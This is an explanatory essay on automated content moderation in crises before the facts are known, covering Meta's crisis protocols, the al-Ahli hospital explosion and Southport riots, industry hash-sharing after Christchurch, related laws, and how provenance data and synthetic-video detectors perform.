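# Automated content moderation in crises when the facts are not yet known

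## What has to be decided before the facts are known

Content moderation means deciding which social media posts stay up, which come down, and which stay up but carry a warning or are shown to fewer people. On the largest platforms, software does most of this. Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes millions of removals a day across Facebook and Instagram, most of them automatic. For most kinds of violation, Meta's systems find over 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it. Meta says over 15,000 human reviewers work alongside the software.

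On an ordinary day, the main difficulty in moderating content is the volume of posts. In the first hours of a war, a terrorist attack or a flood, moderation is also difficult because nobody yet knows what happened. Videos arrive from places no reporter can reach, officials contradict one another, and the same clip may turn out to be a warning, a hoax or an honest mistake. The ground truth, meaning the established facts needed to judge whether a moderation decision was right, may not be available for hours or weeks. In the meantime, the platform has to decide what to do with each post, even if it decides to leave the post alone.

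A platform can make two kinds of mistake with a post. It can take down a post that should have stayed up, which is a wrongful removal, or leave a post up without taking any measure when one was needed, which is a wrongful retention. In a crisis, the platform often can't tell which mistake it has just made, or whether it has made one at all.

Suppose it has rained for days over a river valley, and at nine in the evening someone posts a 30-second phone video of water breaking through a dam. The caption names a dam upstream of a town and tells everyone below it to leave. The post could help people escape in time if the video is real, but it would send families onto flooded roads in the dark for no reason if it is fake.

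### From upload to decision

Platforms build their systems differently, but Meta has published enough about its own to follow the invented dam video through it.

The video first goes through a set of classifiers, models that each score how likely a post is to break a given rule, such as the rules on hate speech or graphic violence. The scores are easiest to use when they are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of all posts scored 0.8 actually break the rule. Classifiers improve by learning from thousands of human decisions, according to Meta (2022), and a new one may start out with low confidence. This is a handicap for the dam video, because a model can learn from past decisions what a slur or a severed limb looks like, but not whether a particular dam is still standing.

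The classifier gives each post a score, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. Enforcement usually relies on a confidence threshold, the score above which the system acts without human review. The threshold is a policy choice, and companies change it. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising in January 2025 that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down.

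Platforms use matching banks to moderate copies of media they have already judged. A bank stores digital fingerprints, or hashes, of that media, and the system treats any new upload with the same fingerprint in the same way. Meta also takes part in a hash database that several companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group (CDT, 2022). Banks save a lot of effort, but they also multiply errors. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, overturned Meta's removal of a drawing of police violence that a Colombian user had posted in September 2020. The Board warned that a bank can amplify one bad entry across the platform.

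Near-copies are even harder to handle. Meta gives the example of a false headline about public health, a screenshot of the same headline with a menu bar across the top, and a third image in which two altered words make the headline accurate. A person can see at a glance that only the third makes a different claim. Matching software removes all three if its settings are loose and misses the screenshot if they are strict. Re-uploads of the invented dam video would raise the same problem, since some users would post it to say that the dam has burst and others would post the same footage to say that it hasn't.

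If the score is uncertain, the video joins a queue for human review. Meta orders the queue by severity (how likely the content is to lead to harm), virality (how fast people are sharing it) and how likely it is to break a rule. The dam video would rank high for severity and probably for virality, but the estimate of whether it breaks a rule would mean very little. *How review teams work* explains that reviewers work through the queues assigned to them, though Meta has begun to shift parts of this work to newer AI systems under the plan in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. A reviewer who can't settle the matter can escalate it to people with more time, context or authority. But even repeated viewing may not settle it, so at some point somebody has to call the dam's operator.

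Fact-checkers, mostly journalists at independent organisations, make that kind of phone call, but their role in moderation is uncertain. In January 2025, Meta decided to replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes. Users or AI systems write these corrections, which appear once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In September 2026, Meta started testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that the public can't yet see the notes and that professional fact-checking continues during the test. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, has asked Meta not to let the notes replace fact-checking after the test. The Oversight Board has also asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace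 fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Some evidence supports the case against relying on community notes alone. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This finding rests on a single website, and notes may well reach posts that no fact-checker ever looks at. Still, a platform that relied on notes alone would have left nearly all of those debunked posts without a correction.

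Meta groups its options for handling a post as "remove, reduce and inform". If a platform removes the video, the number of people who have already seen it depends on the takedown delay, the time between publication and removal. The platform can instead reduce the post's reach by showing it to fewer people or no longer recommending it. To inform viewers, it can add a label saying, for instance, that nobody has confirmed the footage, or a warning screen that viewers must click through. It can also leave the post alone. Each option has an obvious drawback for the hypothetical dam video. If the footage is real, even an "unconfirmed" label could persuade someone to stay in bed instead of leaving.

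### Four questions that crises run together

People who argue about a crisis post are often arguing about different things. At least four questions are in play:

- Is the footage real, or did someone generate or alter it?
- Does it come from the stated place and time?
- Is the claim about it true? (Who fired, how many died, is the dam failing?)
- Does the post break a rule whatever the truth turns out to be?

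The hypothetical dam video could mislead people in three ways. Someone may have made it with a video generator, as people now do with scenes of war. It may be genuine footage of another dam in another year. Or it may be genuine footage of the right dam, filmed that evening, but show water that the operator is deliberately releasing through the spillway. Software that detects synthetic video helps only with authenticity. Provenance data, the metadata or watermarks that record where a file came from and how it was changed, can help with authenticity and sometimes with place and time, but neither tool can distinguish a deliberate release from a breach.

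A platform can't settle a post's authenticity, origin or truth until the facts are known, but it can apply some rules before then. If it restricts images of mutilated bodies, it can apply that rule within minutes, since the bodies look the same whoever did the killing. It can't apply a rule against harmful falsehoods without first settling whether the claim is true. The dam video is hard to judge because water and concrete break no rule about graphic content, so the decision depends entirely on facts that nobody has.

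### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, during the war in Gaza, an explosion struck the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many displaced families were sheltering. The Associated Press soon confirmed video from the hospital showing an orange ball of fire and, in Newsday's account, torn bodies on the grass, children among them. Although other facts about the explosion were disputed, a platform could have decided that same evening whether such pictures needed a warning screen.

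Responsibility and the death toll were still unclear. In the first hours, a civil defence chief put the dead at 300 while sources in Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry put them at 500, according to Reuters' *In deadly day for Gaza, hospital strike kills hundreds*. The ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike. The Israeli military said that a failed rocket from Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group, had hit the hospital. Islamic Jihad denied it, and DW noted that the Israeli claim was impossible to verify independently.

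News organisations had to publish in the middle of this. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructed what readers of the newspaper's website saw that day. In Gaza time, seven hours ahead of New York, it went like this:

| Gaza time | On the New York Times website |
|---|---|
| 8:36 p.m. | A live-blog entry reports that an Israeli strike killed at least 200, citing a health ministry spokeswoman |
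| 8:39 p.m. | Another entry reports that the Israeli military is looking into it |
| 9:09 p.m. | The lead headline reads "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" |
| 9:25 p.m. | The headline runs the full width of the page, with "At Least 500 Dead" beneath it |
| 10:44 p.m. | The line beneath adds that Israel urges caution while it investigates |
| 11:01 p.m. | "Israeli Strike" disappears from the headline, and Israel's account of a misfired rocket appears below |
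| 11:28 p.m. | The headline speaks of hundreds dead in a "blast", and the line beneath it of officials blaming each other |

The body of the coverage attributed the claim to its source from the start, and the Israeli response followed three minutes after the first report, but the newspaper gave the claim too much prominence. In an editors' note on 23 October, it admitted that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. According to The Dispatch's *A Dark Day for the Middle East—and Journalism*, the photograph under the first headline also showed the wrong place, a ruined building in a city some 15 miles to the south.

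Other outlets made mistakes too. A BBC correspondent in Jerusalem said on air that, given the size of the explosion, it was hard to see what it could be other than an Israeli air strike. Two days later the broadcaster conceded that "it was wrong to speculate in this way", as quoted in Press Gazette's *BBC News deputy CEO says broadcaster ‘doubling down’ on getting language right* (2023). Michigan Public (2023) says Reuters and the Associated Press also fell short. By the time the BBC admitted its error, the first version of the story had already led the Palestinian president and the king of Jordan to pull out of a summit with President Biden.

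More time did not simply bring more certainty. Al-Monitor's *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023) reports that on 20 October the weapons experts and analysts interviewed by the news agency AFP still declined to rule out any scenario. The next day the Associated Press (AP) published a visual analysis which concluded that a rocket from Gaza had most likely gone astray. It relied heavily on live Al Jazeera footage in which a projectile seemed to break up over the city. Within hours an analyst on X pointed to footage from another camera, 38 miles from the hospital in the Israeli town of Bat Yam, which showed that the projectile had come from Israel and was too far away to be relevant. In November AP released a new analysis, carried by the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *AP releases new analysis of video of last month’s deadly Gaza hospital*, which dropped the clip but kept the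 conclusion, based on other videos and the modest blast damage. Professionals had misjudged where the projectile was in a genuine, widely watched video, even though there was no doubt about when it was filmed or where the camera stood.

Human Rights Watch (2023) published its findings on 26 November, forty days after the explosion. A crater about 90 centimetres long and at most 40 deep, the sound of a motor before the impact, and heavy fire damage to parked cars pointed to a rocket of the kind that Palestinian groups commonly use. The organisation considered a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely". It had no access to the site and no munition remnants to examine, and it could not determine who had launched the rocket. It also could not corroborate the health ministry's count of 471 dead. The director of the hospital that received the victims had put the toll closer to 250. The research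 group Forensic Architecture has since disputed the rocket account, arguing that all seventeen rockets visible in the suspected salvo had burnt up their fuel in flight. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, says that most investigations favour a Palestinian rocket but that the incident is hotly debated.

Most of the evidence therefore supports one account, but it is not conclusive. A moderator who, on the night of 17 October, removed every post blaming Israel or every post blaming Islamic Jihad would have been acting on a guess.

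### How long rumours stay open

Al-Ahli may be an extreme case. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) measured how long rumours on Twitter stayed unresolved in cases closer to typical. The researchers collected tweets on nine events in 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news: the Ferguson protests in the United States, the shooting at Canada's parliament, the café siege in Sydney, the attack on the French newspaper *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings plane crash. The other four were single rumours, including a secret Prince concert in Toronto and a footballer who supposedly had Ebola. Journalists who had followed the events later went through the widely shared tweets, identified the rumours and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled each one.

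The researchers then sampled 330 conversation threads for close study. The rumour proved true in 159, proved false in 68, and was never resolved in 103. The median time from first tweet to resolution was about two hours for true rumours and over fourteen for false ones. The gap probably arises because police or officials tend to confirm real events, whereas someone has to investigate to establish that an event did not happen.

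Both medians probably understate how long rumours take to resolve. They cover only the 129 threads for which the journalists found a resolving tweet, which leaves out rumours that were never resolved and 98 that were resolved later, elsewhere or in a tweet outside the collection. The 330 threads also belong to only 140 stories, so a few much-discussed stories may strongly affect the results. None of the nine events was a war or a flood, and the data come from an older, more text-based network. The medians are best treated as a rough minimum for the wait; responsibility for the al-Ahli explosion was still unsettled after forty days.

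Among rumours that are eventually resolved, those still open after many hours are more likely to be false than those an hour old. The vast majority of the true ones were resolved within five hours, while many of the false ones were still open after ten. This gives a platform a modest clue, but it helps little with the invented dam video, because people downstream have to decide whether to leave long before five hours are up.

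The platform also cannot tell from users' reactions whether a rumour is true. Users in the study tended to support every rumour, true or false, before it was resolved, and started to deny the false ones in any number only after a debunking. The earlier work that Zubiaga and colleagues review is mixed. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, there was about one tweet debunking false rumours for each tweet supporting them. After the Boston Marathon bombings in 2013, supporting tweets outnumbered the others by 5 to 1 for one false rumour, 18 to 1 for another and 44 to 1 for a third.

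## Recognising a crisis and switching to emergency settings

A platform can recognise a crisis before it knows which of the rumours about it are true. In a hypothetical flood, for example, the platform could respond to days of rain by bringing in reviewers who read the local language before anyone posts a video of a dam. Emergency settings are temporary changes like this one to staffing, the rules or the way the product works. Somebody has to decide when they start and stop.

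### Signals and their weak points

Meta's *How we assess and prepare for global risks* (2024) lists the sources the company follows: public reports, trends in what users post, its intelligence teams and its "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that can warn the company directly. Around elections, its staff also watch the news, user reports and posts that classifiers flag.

A surge in posts or user reports can show up within minutes, but a rumour can cause one as easily as a real event. A surge also depends on people being able to post, so if a flood knocks out a village's phone masts, the platform may see less activity from the place where people most need help. News coverage is a better check, although it comes later and can be wrong, as it was on the night of the al-Ahli explosion.

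Local partners can explain what the numbers mean. In 2025, partners in the Democratic Republic of Congo warned Meta that violence in the east was escalating and might turn communities against each other. The company then designated a crisis, according to its human rights report for that year (Meta, 2026). It had been monitoring the conflict since late 2021 and had already restricted some harmful claims there, so it needed the partners to tell it that a known conflict had become much worse.

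Relying on trusted partners only works if somebody at the company answers them. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, many trusted partners find Meta less responsive than before, partly because its internal teams have lost much of their capacity. If partners stop reporting because a platform neglects them, it may mistake their silence for a sign that nothing is wrong.

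### Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol

Meta's main tool for crises is its Crisis Policy Protocol. The protocol followed from the Oversight Board's 2021 ruling on the suspension of Donald Trump, which recommended that Meta set out how it responds to crises. Meta presented the protocol at a policy forum in January 2022, according to Meta (2023). It announced the protocol that August, after consulting more than 50 outside experts in fields such as conflict prevention and humanitarian response.

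Outsiders can't easily predict when Meta will activate its crisis protocol. Meta's public page, *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023), describes the protocol's aims but gives no entry criteria. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), Meta uses a list of conditions that may or may not lead to activation. When the Board asked for a separate public policy on the protocol, Meta declined, saying the protocol was "not a policy per se", but it did publish slides with examples of situations it might consider.

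Meta's operations staff use a parallel test, the Crisis Assessment Framework, which the company updated in summer 2024. *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), a page that Meta has since extended with its reply to the Board, lists some of the internal signals: how far reports from users or regulators have risen, whether the standard detection tools can keep track of the content, and whether the usual processes leave gaps in accurate and timely enforcement. The last two are especially useful because they concern the platform's own capacity rather than the size of the event. A huge earthquake may require few changes to moderation if the posts about it fit the existing rules, while a single stabbing may require many if a false name for the attacker is spreading.

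Once the protocol is active, Meta can choose from three groups of measures, which Meta (2025) describes in its human rights report for 2024:

- Policy measures include extra guidance for reviewers. Meta may, for instance, withhold strikes, the penalties it records against an account, from people who break the rules on graphic content while trying to draw attention to a war.
- Product measures change what users can do, for example by letting only friends and family comment on a post.
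- People measures move staff to the crisis.

Emergency settings can loosen the rules as well as tighten them, and in a case about the Syrian conflict, the Oversight Board asked Meta to loosen them further. Meta's rules allow calls for violence against groups on its list of dangerous organisations but forbid them against regular armies, however either side behaves. The Board worried that this left users with one-sided and possibly dangerous information, and recommended a new measure under Meta's crisis protocol to offset it.

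The protocol sits alongside several other mechanisms, and Meta can use some of them without it:

| Mechanism | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Policy Protocol | Lets staff choose temporary measures for a designated crisis | 19 situations in 2024 |
| Temporary High-Risk Location | Adds restrictions in a named place, such as a ban on calls to bring weapons | United Kingdom, August 2024 |
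| Integrity Product Operations Center | Brings specialists from across the company together to respond in real time | Elections |
| Crisis Assessment Framework | Helps operations staff decide whether to increase support | India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 |
| Trending Event | Helps fact-checkers find and debunk viral false claims | Israel–Iran war, June 2025 |

Meta says its crisis work covers environmental disasters, so the invented flood would qualify in principle, but the cases it describes at length concern wars and political unrest. In Bangladesh in 2024, the company used the protocol during student protests and the violent crackdown on them, and gave extra protection to the accounts of human rights defenders. In Georgia, it audited its list of slurs and removed fake accounts designed to manipulate public opinion. The 2025 list includes Kashmir, Indonesia and the youth-led protests in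 Madagascar.

Activation does not necessarily change how the software judges posts. Meta lowered some of its confidence thresholds in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, but in June 2025 it kept the same models and thresholds, even as a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa spread. A crisis team can still change a decision by adding context. Meta gives the example of a post on an official page in Tigray, an Ethiopian region then at war with the federal government, that told federal troops to surrender and turn against the prime minister or die. Meta's initial review left the post up, but its crisis response team flagged it again and the company removed it as incitement. The Oversight Board upheld the removal.

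Meta has published less about how it decides that a crisis is over. An operations center usually runs for a set period, which Meta can shorten or extend depending on the risk and on whether regional teams can take over. A center may therefore close while the conflict continues. Meta can also stop and restart the protocol, as it did in Georgia, where it activated the protocol in March 2024 and again that December. A designation can also last a long time. Meta designated Israel in October 2023, and the designation was still in force in June 2025. But Meta ended the temporary product changes of October 2023 during 2024, so it is hard to tell from a designation alone which measures are still in effect.

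### A late decision in the United Kingdom

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. Posts soon gave a false name for the attacker and described him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently come by boat. Users shared one such post more than six million times. Police disputed the rumours at noon on 30 July, but riots began the same day. Protests reached 28 cities and towns, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. A judge lifted the attacker's anonymity on 1 August, but this had no immediate effect on the violence.

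The Oversight Board's ruling of April 2025 concerned three Facebook posts from that week:

- On 31 July, a user called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants" and "terrorists" lived.
- The same day, another user reposted what was probably an AI-generated image of four Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament, one of them waving a knife.
- On 4 August, a user shared a similar image of a giant white man chasing Muslim men, with the time and place of a protest in Newcastle.

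Meta activated the protocol in August and treated the whole country as a high-risk location from 6 to 20 August. All three posts were already online when this period began, and the riots ended a day later, on 7 August. Under the temporary rules, Meta removed any call to bring weapons to a location in the UK or to force entry to high-risk places. It did not set up an operations centre.

The Oversight Board concluded that Meta had acted too late, and the dates support this. The police publicly disputed the rumour at noon on 30 July, and by the end of that day a crowd had thrown bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque. Meta was already using its ordinary tools. Fact-checkers rated several posts containing the false name as false, and Meta says it reduced the visibility of such posts within hours after they appeared.

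It is less clear that earlier activation would have led Meta to remove the three posts. The call to burn buildings broke Meta's everyday rule against incitement, so Meta could have removed it without emergency powers. Users had reported all three posts, but the posts had only been checked automatically. After the Board selected the cases, human reviewers removed the call to burn buildings but found both images acceptable. The Board disagreed about the images and ordered Meta to remove them. Earlier activation would probably have helped only if Meta had also sent more such posts to human reviewers and given them better guidance on images.

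The Board recommended that Meta define core criteria that would be enough to activate the protocol immediately. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined to add any, saying that the protocol has to balance speed and consistency with flexibility. Meta made some progress on another recommendation by giving reviewers new instructions to escalate certain content during a crisis, including images that could lead to imminent violence.

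Meta understandably wants flexibility, since a rigid trigger could impose the wrong measures. But an automatic trigger could be limited to calling in a team and requiring someone to decide on any other measures within an hour.

### False alarms in Bangkok and Paris

Platforms have also responded to emergencies that weren't happening or that their software had misidentified. On 27 December 2016, Facebook activated Safety Check, a feature that lets people in a danger zone tell their friends they are safe, for an "explosion" in Bangkok. A protester had thrown large firecrackers near the prime minister's offices. The Safety Check page linked to a website that was recycling news of the deadly bombing at the city's Erawan Shrine in August 2015, so people who clicked for details could easily think that another bomb had gone off. Facebook switched the feature off after about an hour. It explained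 that a third party had to confirm an incident before activity among local users could trigger Safety Check. That requirement did not prevent the page from linking to news of the wrong incident.

YouTube made a different mistake on 15 April 2019, when Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire. Its software placed an information panel about the September 11 attacks beneath several news channels' live streams of the fire. YouTube had introduced such panels to counter conspiracy theories. The panel's text was accurate, but its placement beneath the streams hinted at terrorism when nobody yet knew the cause of the fire. YouTube acknowledged that its algorithms had made a mistake and disabled the panels on live streams about the fire.

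In both cases, the software detected an event and told the public something about it without a person checking the message. That is a good reason to set a higher bar for public measures than for internal ones. If the dam in the invented flood holds, a platform that called in ten extra reviewers has wasted some wages, but one that put a "dam failure" banner on every phone in the valley can't call back the families who have already driven off.

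### Christchurch and the Content Incident Protocol

The industry's shared emergency procedure has a much narrower trigger. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook, nobody reported the video during the broadcast, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. New Zealand police alerted the company. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, over 1.2 million of them at upload, so some 300,000 got through at first. Users had cropped, filtered and re-recorded the footage, and Facebook shared the fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies.

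After the attack, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the industry body behind the shared hash database, created the Content Incident Protocol. The protocol applies when a perpetrator or accomplice has recorded or streamed a murder or attempted murder, and the footage is spreading on members' platforms or is bound to reach them. The forum then alerts its members, who share hashes of the footage through the database. It first activated the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and used it again in May 2022, after the shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York.

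Matching suits these cases because the hardest questions are already settled. Police have confirmed the attack, the companies have a copy of the video, and their rules forbid a killer's footage of murder whatever the caption. The companies still have to find the copies, with exceptions for news reports that use short extracts.

In the invented example of the dam video, the platform could find every copy within minutes and still not know whether the video was real. If it added the clip to a matching bank as a hoax and the dam really was failing, it would delete every copy of the warning at once. Matching could still help by grouping the copies, so that any later decision, made by other means, applies to all of them.

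It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the shared procedures work, even in the cases they are meant to cover. The *Consultation Report* (2023) from GFMD, a network of organisations that support journalism, notes that such initiatives have a narrow focus and publish too little about their goals and benchmarks for anyone to evaluate them properly.

### What the law requires

Protocols against terrorist content have also served as a model for wider crisis rules. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) drew lessons from them for the European Union's Digital Services Act and recommended ways to protect fundamental rights.

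The act has two articles on crises. Article 36 lets the European Commission order platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services are contributing to a serious threat and to take measures against it. It defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators. The platform chooses the specific measures, which can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not publicly used this power.

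Article 48 covers voluntary protocols that platforms draw up and test in advance with the Commission's help. They can provide for a prominent display of official information, a contact point for crisis management, or extra moderation staff. Each protocol has to state what counts as the extraordinary circumstance, who does what, how the participants decide to activate it and how long the measures will last. It also has to include safeguards for free expression and provide for a public report afterwards. Meta has not made most of these points public for its protocol, and Article 48 does not require it to, since participation is voluntary.

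In June 2025, the British regulator Ofcom proposed adding crisis measures to its codes under the Online Safety Act. Certain larger or riskier services would have to prepare an internal crisis protocol, keep a dedicated channel open for law enforcement and analyse their performance after each crisis. The 2024 riots were a main reason for the proposal. Ofcom planned to make its final decisions in 2026, and the adopted wording may differ from the consultation text.

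Some laws set removal deadlines that apply whether or not there is a crisis. Since June 2022, platforms in the EU have had one hour to remove terrorist content after an order from a national authority. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 and cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. The Indian rules give platforms two hours from a complaint to remove intimate images shared without consent.

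Three hours is short compared with the fourteen or more that the median false rumour took to settle in the study by Zubiaga and colleagues. India's deadline runs from the order, not the post, which may leave a little more time, but a platform that can't establish the facts by then will usually comply. In effect, the official who signs the order then decides what is true. In the invented flood, this might work well if the official had just spoken to the dam's engineers, but it would be dangerous if the authorities wanted to hide that the dam was failing.

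### A checklist for switching on and off

The National Democratic Institute (NDI) advises platforms to map their possible measures before a crisis, define criteria for de-escalation and reassess them regularly. The digital rights group Access Now adds in *Regulating digital platforms* that companies should allocate resources by the scale of the threat to human rights, not by the value of the market. The five items below build on this advice and the cases above, using the invented flood as an example.

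- A named owner. One person, with a deputy for nights and weekends, has the authority to switch the settings on and the duty to switch them off. Partners and officials know how to reach this person.
- A written reason. A few sentences record which signals led to the decision and what remains unknown: "Flood warning in force, posts about the dam up sharply, condition of the dam unconfirmed." The note should not treat the rumour as a fact.
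- A scope by place and language. The settings cover the river valley and the languages people speak there, including those of minorities. They may also need to reach relatives abroad who repost warnings, which a purely geographic setting would miss.
- An end date. For a flood, 48 hours is a reasonable first period. The settings lapse unless the owner writes a new reason for keeping them, so that nobody has to remember to turn them off.
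- A log of every changed setting. Each entry gives the old value, the new value, the time and the person responsible. If the owner ends the restriction on comments but keeps the extra reviewers, the log shows which emergency measures are still running.

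## Judging whether footage and claims are authentic

Emergency settings can bring in more reviewers, but someone still has to judge each post. In the invented flood, a reviewer who opens the dam video at 9:10 can look for provenance data, run a detector, search for older copies, compare the scene with maps and weather reports, check the account that posted it and ask whether anyone else saw the water. These checks take from seconds to hours, and any of them can give the wrong answer.

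Fact-checkers needed all of them in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. That day, US strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026). Real and fabricated pictures of the burials soon circulated together.

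### Provenance data

If a file carries provenance data, a reviewer may be able to judge the file within seconds. In 2026, thousands of people shared an image of an Iranian footballer holding up a pink backpack in memory of the girls killed in Minab. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* explains that the image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, which showed that it came from OpenAI's tools. The fake imitated a real event that March, when members of the national team held up school bags.

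Metadata can also show when someone altered a file. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a viral video appeared to show President Trump watching the raid live. Misbar (2026), an Arab fact-checking site, found that the scene came from a campaign planning session in May 2024. Someone had used AI to replace the maps of US swing states on the wall with simulated feeds from Caracas. The file's metadata, which followed the C2PA industry standard for recording origin and edits, dated the altered version to 3 January 2026. Dating the meeting itself to 2024 required knowledge of the original.

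Watermarks have made some AI images easier to detect, as Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* points out. But a missing watermark means very little. Some generators add none, and many genuine phone videos carry no signed record of their origin. A screen recording creates a new file without the original's metadata, and cropping removes a visible logo, such as the Gemini logo that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact saw on fake pictures of US soldiers in Iranian captivity.

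A watermark doesn't prove that a post is deceptive either. During the same war, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, the pictures were real and the audio was AI-generated. The message still came from his office. Similarly, if the person who filmed the dam brightened the dark footage with an AI tool, the file might carry an AI mark even though the water was real.

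### Detectors for synthetic video

When a file has no useful provenance data, the platform can run a classifier that looks for signs of AI generation in the pixels or motion. Three studies from 2026 tested such detectors in different ways.

For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 synthetic imitations. All clips last five seconds and have no sound. The researchers then measured the AUC of nine published detectors, which is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, although several had exceeded 0.85 on an earlier benchmark.

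People did little better. In 232 sessions, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They could barely tell real clips from those made by one open-source generator, which worked from the first frame of a real video. They called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, compared with 24.0% for real clips. Yet three of the detectors reached an AUC of about 0.8 on the same clips, so software can still pick up traces that people can't see.

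Old training data explains much of the detectors' failure. All nine were trained on a dataset published in 2019, when most fakes were swapped or altered faces. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, and its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. The AUC didn't improve on the fourth, and retraining on clips from a different generator made the detector slightly worse on average. A platform can therefore update a detector to handle new generators, but it has to test whether each update works.

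These results apply only partly to conflict footage. The finding that detectors fall behind new generators probably applies, because it concerns the generators and the training data more than the scene. The exact rates don't apply, because the test clips are steady and well lit and show one clearly visible face, while a war or flood video may show smoke, darkness and no face. The researchers also excluded clips with captions or logos, which crisis videos often have.

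*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors under conditions much closer to those of a crisis. About half of its source videos are surveillance footage or show crime, disasters or war. The test set has 10,000 clips, roughly 70% of them synthetic or manipulated, each compressed between one and twenty times to simulate reposting on services such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. With thresholds set to flag 1% of real videos, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes.

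The study separates several causes of failure:

- New generators and unfamiliar content. One detector's AUC dropped from 0.74 on an existing benchmark to 0.63 on the new clips, before any simulated reposting.
- Re-encoding. The detector WaveRep scored 0.93 on the clips before reposting and close to 0.5 after five rounds of compression. It relies on faint, fine-grained patterns, which compression tends to discard.
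- Camera effects. The detector D3 coped well with compression, but its false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points on real videos with effects such as hunting autofocus or grain from low light.
- The subject itself. Two detectors built on models that interpret both images and language caught 13 to 14 percentage points fewer fakes in scenes of war, disaster, crime and the like. The researchers suspect that chaotic, low-quality footage is simply what people expect from such events.

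The invented dam video could have all four problems. Someone filmed it on a phone, at night and in the rain, and neighbours may have forwarded it through several group chats before it reached the platform. The study is limited because it simulated the reposting and used mostly open models as generators, but it is a better guide to the dam video than any test on talking-head videos.

A detector can also score well on a benchmark by using a shortcut. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, examined four datasets used to train and compare detectors. Video files store some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. On one benchmark, counting these frame types separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999, without analysing the images. The real clips in that benchmark were much longer than the generated ones and ran at a different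 frame rate. A detector trained on such data may learn to recognise where a file came from instead of how it was made.

A detector can wrongly flag many more real videos when a platform uses it on footage that differs from its benchmark. Cakiroglu and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the real clips in a detector's benchmark, then applied them to six public collections of real video. Every set of features they tested flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one of these collections. In the worst case, a detector flagged every sampled clip from a collection distributed at only three frames per second.

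The false-alarm rate returned to about 5% when the researchers reset each threshold using real videos from the new collection. One detector then caught 22% of the fakes instead of 39%, while another fell only from 95% to 93%. Before a flood, a platform could collect videos from the region that it knows are real, run them through its own compression and use them to set its thresholds. The sample would need to include some dark, wet and shaky footage, because those conditions cause false alarms.

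### What a flag means

The probability that a flagged clip is synthetic depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of clips in circulation that are synthetic. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips about the invented flood are synthetic. A detector that catches 80% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of real ones would flag 160 synthetic clips and 80 real ones. The probability that a flagged clip is synthetic would then be 160 out of 240, or about 0.67.

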